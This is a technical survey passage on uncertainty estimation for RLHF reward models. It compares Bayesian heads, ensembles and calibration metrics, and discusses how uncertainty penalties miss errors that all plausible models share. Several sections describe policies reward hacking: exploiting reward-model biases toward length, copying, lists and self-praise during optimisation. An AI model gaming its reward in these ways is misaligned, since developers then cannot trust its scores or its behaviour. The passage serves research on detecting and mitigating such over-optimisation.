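*RewardUQ* does only part of this. Its Bayesian head builds H from the differences between embeddings but then computes each answer's uncertainty separately, as √(zᵀH⁻¹z). For example, if two answers have embeddings (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, 3), where the 3 reflects the prompt, and H is diag(100, 1), each reward has a standard deviation of about 3.0, but the margin between them has one of only 0.1. If the rewards are 1 and −1, the margin is 2, but the intervals of one standard deviation around the rewards overlap. *RewardUQ* would therefore count the model as unconfident about this preference, even though the margin is estimated quite precisely. This problem arises within a single posterior, without any disagreement between separately trained models.

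Many training algorithms need only reward differences. Some subtract the average reward of other answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward, so the shift cancels. The uncertainty of the resulting training signal is the standard deviation of this difference, and an ensemble or Laplace approximation can estimate it without a pairwise network.

However, differences within a group can't reveal an error that all the answers share. If a policy has learned to begin every answer with the same strange phrase, the phrase's effect on the reward cancels out of those differences, however uncertain that effect is. To find out how far the policy has drifted into unfamiliar territory, a developer would need to compare its answers with some from the original model.

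Another reply is to centre the rewards during training, as *RewardUQ* does with its penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)². In the example, the penalty is 1 for model A and 121 for model B. Ignoring any other regularisation, moving both models' rewards to 0.5 and −0.5 would reduce the penalty to zero and remove the spread. *RewardUQ* calls centring a crucial step that researchers often overlook.

The centring penalty applies only to the training pairs, so separately trained heads may still differ by a shift on a new prompt. Centring also gives a pair of excellent answers the same average reward as a pair of terrible ones, so a centred reward doesn't measure absolute quality. When several answers to the new prompt are available, subtracting each head's average reward over those answers removes the shift exactly. Training on individual ratings instead of comparisons would avoid the problem, but such ratings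 are scarcer.

### Models that output a mean and a variance

Some reward models are trained to output their own variance. *RewardUQ* describes a group of methods that predict a mean μ and a variance v for each answer's reward and treat the reward as a Gaussian draw. If the draws for two answers are independent, the margin has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance v₁ + v₂, and the preference probability is approximately

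σ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(v₁ + v₂)/8)).

A model can learn both outputs from ordinary comparisons by maximising this probability for the answers that raters chose. The formula has the same form as the Laplace correction, but its variance describes how the reward itself varies, for example from one rater to the next. In the Laplace approximation, the variance represents ignorance about fixed true weights.

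Suppose half the raters give a blunt answer a reward of 3 and the other half give it −3, while everyone gives a bland answer 0. Both answers have a mean of 0, but the blunt one has a variance of 9. If everyone gives a third answer −2, raters prefer the bland answer to it 88% of the time and the blunt answer only 63% of the time. A model with a single score per answer would have to give the blunt answer a lower reward than the bland one to fit this result, even though their average rewards are the same. A model that outputs a Gaussian mean and variance can represent the disagreement, but not the two camps of raters, because a Gaussian has only one peak.

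Comparisons determine this variance only indirectly. If raters split 77 to 23, the mean margin could be 1.2 with no variance, or 2.4 with a total variance of 7.6. The model can tell these cases apart only from comparisons of the same or similar answers with several others, since a high variance pulls all of an answer's preference probabilities towards 0.5. Variation that two answers share has no effect on the comparison. For example, a rater in a generous mood may give both higher rewards but will still make the same choice.

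This variance is aleatoric, so with more raters the estimate for the blunt answer settles near the true amount of disagreement instead of falling to zero. On proofs in an unfamiliar notation, the predicted variance may be large or small because the network extrapolates both the mean and the variance from z. The preference loss does not train it to predict high variance for texts unlike its training data.

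Engineers can get both quantities by training several models that each output a mean and a variance. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this decomposition for regression: the average of the models' variances measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means measures epistemic uncertainty. For reward models, the means should be mean margins between two responses, so that a constant one model adds to every reward for a prompt doesn't count as disagreement. If two models predict margins of 4 and 0, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 4.

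The distinction affects what a policy learns. Subtracting the predicted variance from the reward discourages answers that divide raters, so the blunt answer would score lower than the bland one even with unlimited data. Some developers may want this, but the penalty offers no particular protection against answers that the reward model has never learned to score.

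## Fourth view: uncertainty misses errors that all plausible models share

Sceptics accept that Bayesian heads, ensembles and distance-aware networks can give high uncertainty where the training data don't determine the reward. They object that some of a reward model's worst errors occur where the data strongly support a wrong value. If raters tended to favour longer answers, every model that fits their choices well will favour them too, so the models will agree with one another.

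Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons between article summaries. The resulting model learned to copy the articles' opening sentences. The project's researchers blamed raters who, under time pressure, took copied text as a quick sign of accuracy and preferred it.

### A confident error in the two-axis example

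Suppose the first entry of the embedding in the two-axis example measures an answer's length, in units of 100 words. Raters preferred the longer answer in 88% of the 943 comparisons, so the fitted head is (2, 0), and the margin's standard deviation is 0.1 per unit of length. Suppose also that the raters were in a hurry, and that careful readers would not have cared about length. The correct first weight is then 0, which is 20 standard deviations from the estimate.

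If a policy makes an answer t units longer, the reward rises by 2t and the uncertainty by 0.1t. A cautious developer might subtract β standard deviations:

penalised reward = 2t − 0.1βt = (2 − 0.1β)t.

This still rises with t for every β below 20. A 95% interval corresponds to a β of about 2, which leaves 90% of the incentive to write longer answers. A β above 20 would remove that incentive, but it would also remove the reward for any real quality that the raters had judged correctly from the same amount of evidence.

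More data from the same hurried raters makes this worse. With 94,300 comparisons, the first entry of H grows from 100 to about 9,900, and the standard deviation per unit falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The weight stays at 2, so the error is as large as before, but β would now have to exceed 200.

Some methods instead subtract λ times the variance, which grows with the square of t. The penalised reward, 2t − 0.01λt², then peaks at t = 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, that is 200 units, or 20,000 words, although the training answers differed by only 100 words. A Gaussian process would stop the policy much sooner. But an answer one unit longer than its rival is typical of the training data, and the model already overrates it by 2.

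The theorem behind AdvPO does not cover this case either, since Zhang and colleagues assume that raters choose according to the true reward.

### Bias and variance

In statistical terms, this error is bias rather than variance. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) divides a model's expected error into label noise, variance and bias. Variance is how much the prediction would change with a new training sample or random seed, and bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the truth. The paper argues that posteriors and ensembles estimate only parts of the variance, because nobody can measure bias without knowing the truth.

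To demonstrate this, they fitted an ensemble of networks to a curve that oscillates rapidly on its left side, where the data have almost no noise. Regularisation made the networks all miss the oscillations in the same way. Epistemic uncertainty stayed low there, while the networks' estimate of label noise rose to account for the error. A developer would conclude from these figures that more data could not help, when it probably would.

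Rater bias is even harder to detect, because this decomposition treats the label distribution as the truth. A reward model with no bias or variance in this sense would exactly reproduce the hurried raters' preference for longer responses.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *RewardUQ* defines epistemic uncertainty as coming only from limited data, which excludes rater bias. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) describes a similar split over errors in the choice of model, which most practitioners ignore and others count as epistemic.

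### What agreement can and cannot show

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general form of the argument for any panel of judges or reward models. With scores on a common scale, judge j's score for an answer is q + eⱼ, where q is the answer's true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Adding some feature of the answer, such as its length relative to the average, to q and subtracting it from every eⱼ leaves all the scores unchanged. So neither the scores nor any measure of disagreement computed from them can show whether longer answers are better or every judge overrates them. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

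They also derive what disagreement does measure. Suppose J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, and let disagreement be the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If the judges have no separate offsets for each prompt, then

variance of the mean score's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The variance of the mean score's error and the disagreement add up to σ², so among panels of equally accurate judges, the panel that disagrees least has the least accurate mean score. With five judges and independent errors, the variance is 0.2σ² and the disagreement is 0.8σ². With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.84σ² and the disagreement is 0.16σ². Adding judges to the second panel can't bring the variance below 0.8σ². Within a single panel, disagreement may still be higher on some answers than on others, which can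 reveal errors that the judges don't share.

In one experiment, Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging four learned judges reduced the error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would. The estimate could be too high or too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge. That judge's own mistakes look like errors common to the whole panel, and any mistakes it shares with the panel aren't counted.

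### Selection for confident mistakes

Optimisation makes shared errors more frequent among the answers it selects. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores 980 of them accurately but greatly overrates the other 20. An uncertainty estimate that flags 18 of those 20 and no others is an excellent detector, since only 2 of the 982 unflagged answers (0.2%) are overrated. But if a developer keeps the highest-scoring unflagged answer, it will almost certainly be one of those 2.

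In reinforcement learning, the policy would write more answers like the one that passed. A penalty on uncertainty thus steers optimisation away from errors that plausible models disagree about and towards errors they share, so low uncertainty late in training is weaker evidence of a correct score than low uncertainty at the start.

Afrin and Shihab bound how much best-of-n sampling inflates the score. If the errors of the mean score have tails no heavier than a Gaussian with variance v, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any offset common to all answers to the prompt. This bound grows slowly, doubling between n = 10 and n = 10,000. The result does not extend to full policy training, where the errors can grow as the policy changes.

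### Three ensemble studies

Researchers first tested these ideas on ensembles of fully fine-tuned reward models, which can differ more than several heads on one frozen network. Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned it on a random half of the human comparisons between summaries. They then used the ensemble for active learning, where the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and chose one to label, up to a total of 4,096. Neither choosing the pair with the most disagreement nor Thompson sampling did significantly better than choosing at random.

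To find out why, they replaced the human raters with a reward model trained on all the human data, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, even though its average probabilities were well calibrated against human labels. Because this reward model also supplied the labels for the test, rater bias can't explain the weak correlation. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Dwaracherla and colleagues later had more success with Thompson sampling, but their algorithm could choose among newly written answers, while Gleave and Irving's had to choose from existing pairs.

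In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported much better results. They used the set-up of Gao and colleagues and trained five proxy reward models on labels from a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. Each proxy had 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and the proxies differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the data. In a second version, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five rewards by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

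For best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Over-optimisation did not occur with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence from the initial policy. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

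The experiment did not test the kind of error that most concerns sceptics, because its labels were flipped at random and so gave the proxies no shared bias, such as one towards longer answers. One of its measurements also fits the selection argument. With noisy labels, the variance among the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when the researchers penalised that variance. Coste and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevented the policy from exploiting individual proxies. That is plausible, but some over-optimisation remained without a KL penalty, so the policy had probably also found errors that the proxies shared.

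In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each size and task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. When choosing the best of 64 summaries, however, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not.

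The table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy, according to a still larger T5 reward model:

| Reward used to choose among 64 summaries | Mean reward | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | – |
| Five that differ in fine-tuning seed | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Five that differ in pretraining seed | 90.0% | 89.5% |

Using different pretraining seeds more than doubled the ensemble's benefit. Subtracting the standard deviation added nothing at this size and about one percentage point at the smallest size, so most of the gain came from averaging rather than from avoiding uncertain answers.

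The larger T5 model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, to grade the policies trained by reinforcement learning, and found more over-optimisation. A gold reward trained on the same labels as the proxy can therefore hide errors that the two share.

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five changes in the trained policies' answers that ensembles did not prevent. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant, but roughly half of the trained policy's answers. Summaries of online posts became twice as long, and so did the passages they copied from the posts. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the preference data, but not how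 much each change bothered readers.

Biased labels could explain the growth in length and copying, because the raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copied text. They do not explain the lists, which were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The reward models seem to have shared a preference for lists that the labels did not clearly support. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that policies can produce answers so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction, and they recommend methods that measure this distance. Such methods might help with summaries of twice the usual length, but they are less promising for lists, which already appeared in the training data. Only the frequency of lists was new, and no measure computed on one answer at a time can detect that.

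### Later results

Later work has mostly confirmed that ensembles help but don't remove shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgements of several language models. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell.

Afrin and Shihab tested five learned judges on similar problems, measuring true quality by checking the final answer. They used the judges to pick the best of 32 answers from a small language model. Using all five together raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over single judges and inflated the score less. A penalty on disagreement gave 10.8% correct picks, against 10.0% for the plain mean, a difference well within sampling error. The small model solved only 3% of the problems on a typical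 attempt, so the test could not detect modest differences between methods.

Ensembles also now take less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear heads on one shared network and found less over-optimisation than with a single reward model. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, which also change the layers below the head, worked better than linear heads. Together with the effect of pretraining seeds, this suggests that ensembles protect better when their members share less of the network, and heads fitted to a frozen network share everything below them.

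### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of uncertainty estimates reply that an estimate doesn't have to catch every failure to be useful. The smaller KL penalty in the experiments by Coste and colleagues is a practical benefit, because a KL penalty limits good changes to the policy as well as bad ones. A policy also may not find every shared error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a judge and trained policies against it. Policies exploited a lexical bias and a bias towards self-praise on both datasets tested, so the proxy reward rose while the reward without the bias stalled or fell. In two other settings, policies did not appear to exploit the bias, which the paper attributes to the rewarded behaviour being rare. It adds that policies might have found those biases too with longer training, so this protection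 may be temporary.

Another reply is that more varied models would share fewer errors. Suppose a second group of raters in the two-axis example is indifferent to length, and a reward model trained on their choices has a first weight of 0. The average weight of the two models is 1, and so is the standard deviation, so subtracting one standard deviation removes the incentive to write longer answers. With the original data alone, removing it took 20 standard deviations. But if the second group likes length only a little less than the first, with a weight of 1.5, the average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so removing the incentive takes 7 standard deviations.

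Some evidence for this reply comes from work on images. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, got its best results from an ensemble of different reward models, probably because their individual biases averaged out. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly averaging over separate training runs reduces reward hacking. But if the runs use the same labels, adding more only moves the average closer to what they share, including the raters' bias. A developer with one frozen reward model would have to run others alongside it, preferably trained on different people's preferences, and would lose much of the saving in compute.

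Labelled errors offer a more direct remedy. Suppose a developer asks careful readers to compare 25 pairs of answers that differ only in length. The reward model predicts that they will prefer the longer answer 88% of the time, but they prefer it about half the time. The gap is 38 percentage points and the standard error is 10, so 25 careful labels are enough to reveal an error that 94,300 hurried labels reinforced. A probe trained on enough such careful labels would learn to assign low confidence to verdicts based on length.

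The developer must either suspect length in advance or label enough varied pairs for a probe to find the pattern among thousands of embedding entries. The new labels must also be free of the same bias. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in a reference score look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Two reference scores with independent errors would solve this. If one multiplies the judges' deviations from the first reference by their deviations from the second and averages the products, the references' errors cancel. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two learned references from different model families, the rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one reference must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

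Ruling out a shared error also takes far more labels than exposing a large one. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify an upper limit on the judges' error using 80 pairs of answers to math problems, but the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

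## How confidence is scored, and how the methods compare

The studies described so far used several different measures, and a method's ranking can change with the measure. Comparing methods fairly therefore requires knowing what each measure can miss.

### One judge, four confidence scores

Suppose an LLM judge is right on 77% of its verdicts, and four engineers each assign different confidence scores to those verdicts. The last column of the table gives the judge's accuracy on the more confident half of the verdicts, with the other half sent to a person.

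| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy, top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 for every verdict | 0 | 0.177 | 0.50 | 77% |
| 0.99 for one half (99% right), 0.55 for the other (55% right) | 0 | 0.129 | 0.81 | 99% |
| 0.95 for every verdict | 0.180 | 0.209 | 0.50 | 77% |
| 0.99 for right verdicts, 0.98 for wrong ones | 0.218 | 0.221 | 1.00 | 100% |

To compute the ECE, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, usually of width 0.1. In each bin B they take the gap between the share of right verdicts, acc(B), and the average confidence, conf(B). They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

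ECE = Σ (|B|/n) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|.

A constant confidence of 0.77 therefore has an ECE of zero. *Know What You Don't Know*, a 2025 paper on models that score individual reasoning steps, warns that binned measures can unfairly favour a predictor that has collapsed to the dataset average. ECE also misses errors that cancel within a bin. If a judge gives a confidence of 0.75 to all its verdicts on mathematics and law, and is right on 95% of the mathematics and 55% of the law, the bin shows no calibration error if the two subjects are equally common.

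The Brier score, the average of (c − y)² for confidence c and outcome y, responds to both calibration and discrimination. To see how, group the verdicts by confidence, and let group k contain a share wₖ of the verdicts, with confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ. If a is the overall accuracy, then

Brier = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, which is subtracted, measures discrimination, because it grows as the groups' accuracies spread out. The last term depends only on how often the judge is right. For the score with two levels, the result is 0 − 0.048 + 0.177 = 0.129.

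You can't always tell from a Brier score alone which of these terms is responsible. In the table, the confidence score that separates right from wrong verdicts perfectly has the worst Brier score, because its miscalibration term is 0.221. An engineer with a few labels could map 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0, which would bring the Brier score to zero. The constant 0.95 has a slightly better Brier score, but mapping it to another value can't bring that score below 0.177. Brier scores are also hard to compare between judges. A judge that is right on 95% of its verdicts and always reports 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.048, which is better than every row of the table, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

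AUROC measures how often a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure overconfidence. It also depends on which mistakes the judge makes. If retraining corrects the mistakes that were easiest to detect, the subtle ones remain, and AUROC may fall even though the judge has improved.

Developers who plan to send doubtful cases to a person can test a confidence score by withholding the least confident verdicts and plotting the error rate among the rest against coverage, the share of verdicts kept. For a given judge, a better score gives a smaller area under this curve. In the example, the area is 0.08 for the two-level score and 0.23 for either constant score. But the area also depends on the judge's accuracy, so a judge that is right on 95% of verdicts gets 0.05 even with a constant score.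 Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore rescale the area so that the best possible ordering gets 0 and a random ordering gets 1.

### Bin choice and the Kuiper statistic

ECE depends on the choice of bins. In the last row of the table, 0.98 and 0.99 fall into the same bin of width 0.1, which gives an ECE of 0.218. If they were in separate bins, the ECE would be 0.233.

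Chance has a larger effect on ECE, because a bin with few verdicts rarely shows exactly the expected accuracy, and taking absolute values keeps these random gaps from cancelling. A perfectly calibrated judge whose confidence on the 620 pairs of JudgeBench is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would still have an ECE of about 0.03 with five bins and about 0.09 with fifty. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods on a test of this size therefore mean little.

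The Kuiper statistic avoids bins. Researchers sort the n verdicts by confidence S and keep a running total of the differences between the outcome R (1 or 0) and the confidence:

Cₖ = (1/n) Σ (Rⱼ − Sⱼ)Wⱼ, summed over the k least confident verdicts.

The statistic is the highest value of this running total minus the lowest, including its starting value of zero. *Calibrating LLM Judges* sets the weight W equal to S, so that errors at high confidence count more. This suits developers who keep the confident verdicts and send the others elsewhere.

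Because the total is cumulative, overconfidence in one range can cancel underconfidence in the next. If five equal groups of verdicts are alternately overconfident and underconfident by 0.1, the ECE is 0.1 but the Kuiper statistic is only about 0.02. Giving every verdict a confidence equal to the judge's accuracy also produces a Kuiper statistic near zero, if the verdicts are in random order.

The Kuiper statistic and ECE can rank methods differently. For the judge GPT-OSS-20B on JudgeBench, *Calibrating LLM Judges* reports a lower (better) Kuiper statistic for the linear probe than for the majority of repeated runs (0.060 against 0.074), but a higher (worse) ECE (0.126 against 0.100). The paper uses the Kuiper statistic as its main measure because it is more stable.

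### Why preference pairs need both orders

Preference datasets usually list the preferred answer first. If researchers compute the model's probability that the first answer wins, the correct label is always 1, which distorts the ECE.

A perfectly calibrated reward model can have a high expected calibration error (ECE) if the preferred answer is always listed first. Suppose a model gives one answer in each of 100 pairs a 0.8 probability of being preferred, and raters prefer that answer in 80 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated on these pairs. With the preferred answer listed first, however, the model gives the first answer 0.8 in 80 pairs and 0.2 in the other 20, while the observed frequency in both groups is 100%. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.8, and weighting them by group size gives an ECE of 0.32. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) points out that only a perfect predictor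 whose probabilities are all 0 or 1 could reach an ECE of zero on such data.

They propose to enter every pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. The example then has 100 entries at 0.8, 80 of them labeled 1, and 100 entries at 0.2, 20 of them labeled 1. The ECE is zero, as it should be. A reward model needs no extra computation, because swapping the answers only changes p to 1 − p. An LLM judge's output may depend on the order of the answers, so developers have to run it on both orders.

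Doubling also makes exactly half of the labels 1 in any dataset, so a model that always answers 0.5 has an ECE of zero on all of them. This model can't choose between any two answers, and unlike a constant confidence of 0.77, it doesn't require knowing how often the judge is right. Its flaw is visible in both its Brier score of 0.25 and its AUROC of 0.5.

The number of bins also affects the ECE here. Suppose a reward model gives 0.55 to its preferred answer and 0.45 to the other, and is right on 90% of pairs. With ten bins, the two probabilities fall on different sides of the boundary at 0.5, and the ECE is 0.35. With five bins, both fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6. The average probability in that bin is 0.5, and so is the share of labels equal to 1, so the ECE is zero. Any odd number of equal-width bins has a middle bin with this defect, which matters most for models whose probabilities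 cluster near 0.5.

Some researchers still score each pair in only one order. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, a September 2026 paper on learning rewards for control tasks, compares five methods by ECE and Brier score on data where the second item always wins. Its calibration diagrams therefore cover only half of the probability range. If the ECE uses the same labels, it counts justified uncertainty as calibration error. The Brier score doesn't have this problem when the model's two probabilities add up to 1, because swapping the items leaves the score unchanged, with (p − 1)² = ((1 − p) − 0)².

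### Noisy labels and choices among several answers

Noise in the training labels can lower the ECE while making the model worse. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons, with different amounts of label noise, and tested it on RewardBench. The ECE fell as the noise increased. Near 50% noise, the model's probabilities collapsed towards 0.5, where the ECE is zero by construction.

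Noise in the test labels can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model gives 0.95 to pairs on which it is right 95% of the time, and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, it will seem to be right on only 86%. A model can also look underconfident if it learns from raters who often disagree and is then tested on pairs with a clear answer. A score of 0.77 may predict the raters' choices well but be too low for the test pairs.

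Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee calibration on choices among more than two answers. In best-of-n sampling, a developer wants to know the probability that the chosen answer is the best of the n. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model puts this probability at e^r for the chosen answer divided by the sum of e^r over all the answers. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, prove that calibration over full rankings implies calibration on pairs and on top choices, but not the reverse, and that neither pairwise nor top-choice calibration implies the other. They also found that, among reward models tested on the benchmark RewardBench 2, calibration correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with accuracy. A low calibration error may therefore partly reflect higher accuracy.

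### How RewardUQ scores uncertainty

*RewardUQ*, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in February 2026, is the most systematic comparison on reward models. Each method it compares gives every answer a reward r and an uncertainty u, which set the reward's bounds at r − βu and r + βu, where β is a scaling factor. The smallest and largest differences between two answers' rewards within these bounds give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that one answer is preferred to the other.

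They measure the ECE in both orders and add a bound calibration error, which counts only violations of the bounds. For the lower bounds, it is

Σ (|B|/n) · max(average lower bound in B − observed frequency in B, 0).

If a model gives 0.90 to pairs where the first answer wins 80% of the time, those pairs contribute 0.10 to the ECE. A lower bound of 0.75 on the same pairs adds nothing to the bound error, while a lower bound of 0.85 adds 0.05. The formula for upper bounds mirrors the one for lower bounds, and scoring each pair in both orders makes the two errors equal.

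A method can reach a bound error of zero by giving bounds so wide that they are never violated. If a method instead reports no uncertainty, both bounds equal the prediction. Overestimates and underestimates are equally common when pairs appear in both orders, so the bound error is then exactly half of the ECE. A bound error of 0.04 is therefore a weak result for a model whose ECE is 0.08, because zero-width bounds would give the same error.

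The main comparison uses a ranking score. A prediction is confident if the intervals around the two rewards do not overlap, which means that the margin exceeds β times the sum of the two uncertainties. Let CT and CF be the numbers of confident predictions that are true and false, and T and F the numbers of all true and false predictions. Then

RS_α = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

With α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of incorrect predictions that are confident. If a model is confident in 40 of its 100 correct predictions and 2 of its 10 incorrect ones, RS₀ = 40/100 − 2/10 = 0.2. With α = 1, the score is (CT − CF)/n, which gives much more weight to accuracy. The researchers chose α = 0.2 as a compromise.

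The table below applies the score to that model and to three others. *RewardUQ* uses the first three sets of counts to show that very different models can have the same RS₀. The last row is a model with no uncertainty estimate, so every prediction counts as confident.

| Correct: confident / unconfident | Incorrect: confident / unconfident | RS₀ | RS₀.₂ | RS₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | 2 / 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
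| 42 / 63 | 1 / 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 70 / 30 | 5 / 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 100 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The model without any uncertainty estimate ranks first by the study's score because of the size of the score's two denominators. With 100 correct and 10 incorrect predictions, marking a correct one as unconfident lowers the score by 1/102, and marking an incorrect one as unconfident raises it by 1/30. Marking predictions as unconfident therefore raises the score only if they include at least one error for every 3.4 correct predictions. In the top row, the error rate is 12% among unconfident predictions and 5% among confident ones, but RS₀.₂ still falls because the unconfident predictions include only one error for every 7.5 correct ones.

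Accuracy also raises the score by itself. For a model with no uncertainty estimate, RS₀.₂ rises from 0.40 to 0.62 when accuracy goes from 80% to 90%. The penalty for a given rate of confidence among errors also shrinks as accuracy grows. By *RewardUQ*'s calculation, the penalty's weight drops from 0.77 to 0.56 when accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. A high rank can therefore come from good uncertainty estimates or from an accurate model with narrow intervals.

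### What RewardUQ tested and found

The researchers compared four methods. Two of them keep the network frozen:

- a Bayesian linear head, which uses a Laplace approximation
- an ensemble of 20 small perceptron heads

The other two fine-tune the language model:

- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 samples, on a model trained by direct preference optimisation

The experiments started from two families of models: general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen 3 models already tuned as reward models. Training used one of three preference datasets, which were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork collection (77,000) and the mix used to train the language model Tulu 3 8B (273,000). All tests used RewardBench, with results averaged over its four categories (ordinary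 chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning).

The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using 1,000 validation comparisons from UltraFeedback. They picked the settings with the highest RS₀.₂ among those with an ECE below 0.05 and a bound error below 0.01. These limits exclude badly calibrated models but don't require informative intervals. A model with an ECE of 0.015 and zero-width intervals would meet both limits.

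The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the ensemble of heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both frozen-network methods did much better with a Skywork base, but on general-purpose Qwen 3 models they did worse than the two methods that fine-tune the network. Some of the gain from Skywork comes from higher accuracy, since the Skywork bases raised the share of correct predictions as well as the share of confident correct ones.

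The ranking score improved less and less as models grew larger. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, because confident errors fell more slowly with size than confident correct predictions rose. The smallest models instead gave mostly probabilities close to 0.5, and their confident predictions were slightly overconfident.

Calibration differed little between the methods. The ECE was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. The ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model was a clear exception, as its bound error rose sharply. The researchers suspect that large models cause unstable overfitting. According to the *RewardUQ* project page, all methods stay under both limits in every configuration, but this omits the exception.

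*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) reports an ECE on RewardBench of 26.7% for an untuned language model with 32 billion parameters, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of its own probabilistic reward model. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the paper first grouped its scores into bad, normal and good. The same three models had accuracies of 70%, 81% and 91%, which fits the correlation that Thies and colleagues found.

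### Frozen embeddings or a trained network

These results support the first view only when the network has already been trained to predict preferences, as a deployed reward model has. A linear head on its frozen embeddings can then match or beat methods that change the whole network. The frozen embeddings of a general-purpose model appear to lack some of the information the head needs.

The results are a much weaker test of the third view, because none of the four methods constrains the network to preserve distances between inputs. The LoRA ensemble and the dropout model learn from ordinary preference losses, so their lead on general-purpose models shows the value of training on preferences. The LoRA ensemble does let the representation vary between members, as some supporters of the third view recommend, but the researchers tested it only up to 4 billion parameters, so the study doesn't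 show whether it would overtake the frozen methods at 32 billion.

The choice of β also makes the ranking less certain. The researchers set β to 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A common value wouldn't have been fair either, because the uncertainties have different scales. But the ranking score tests each method at only one β, and the Bayesian head might lose its lead at another. A curve of accuracy against coverage would show how well each method discriminates at every threshold, without requiring a choice of β.

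The study also trained no policy. The researchers chose not to because the details of reinforcement learning would make it hard to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. That is reasonable for comparing estimators, but RewardBench consists of fixed pairs not selected for scoring highly under the reward model being tested, so the results give little information about answers that a policy has optimised.

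### Later comparisons

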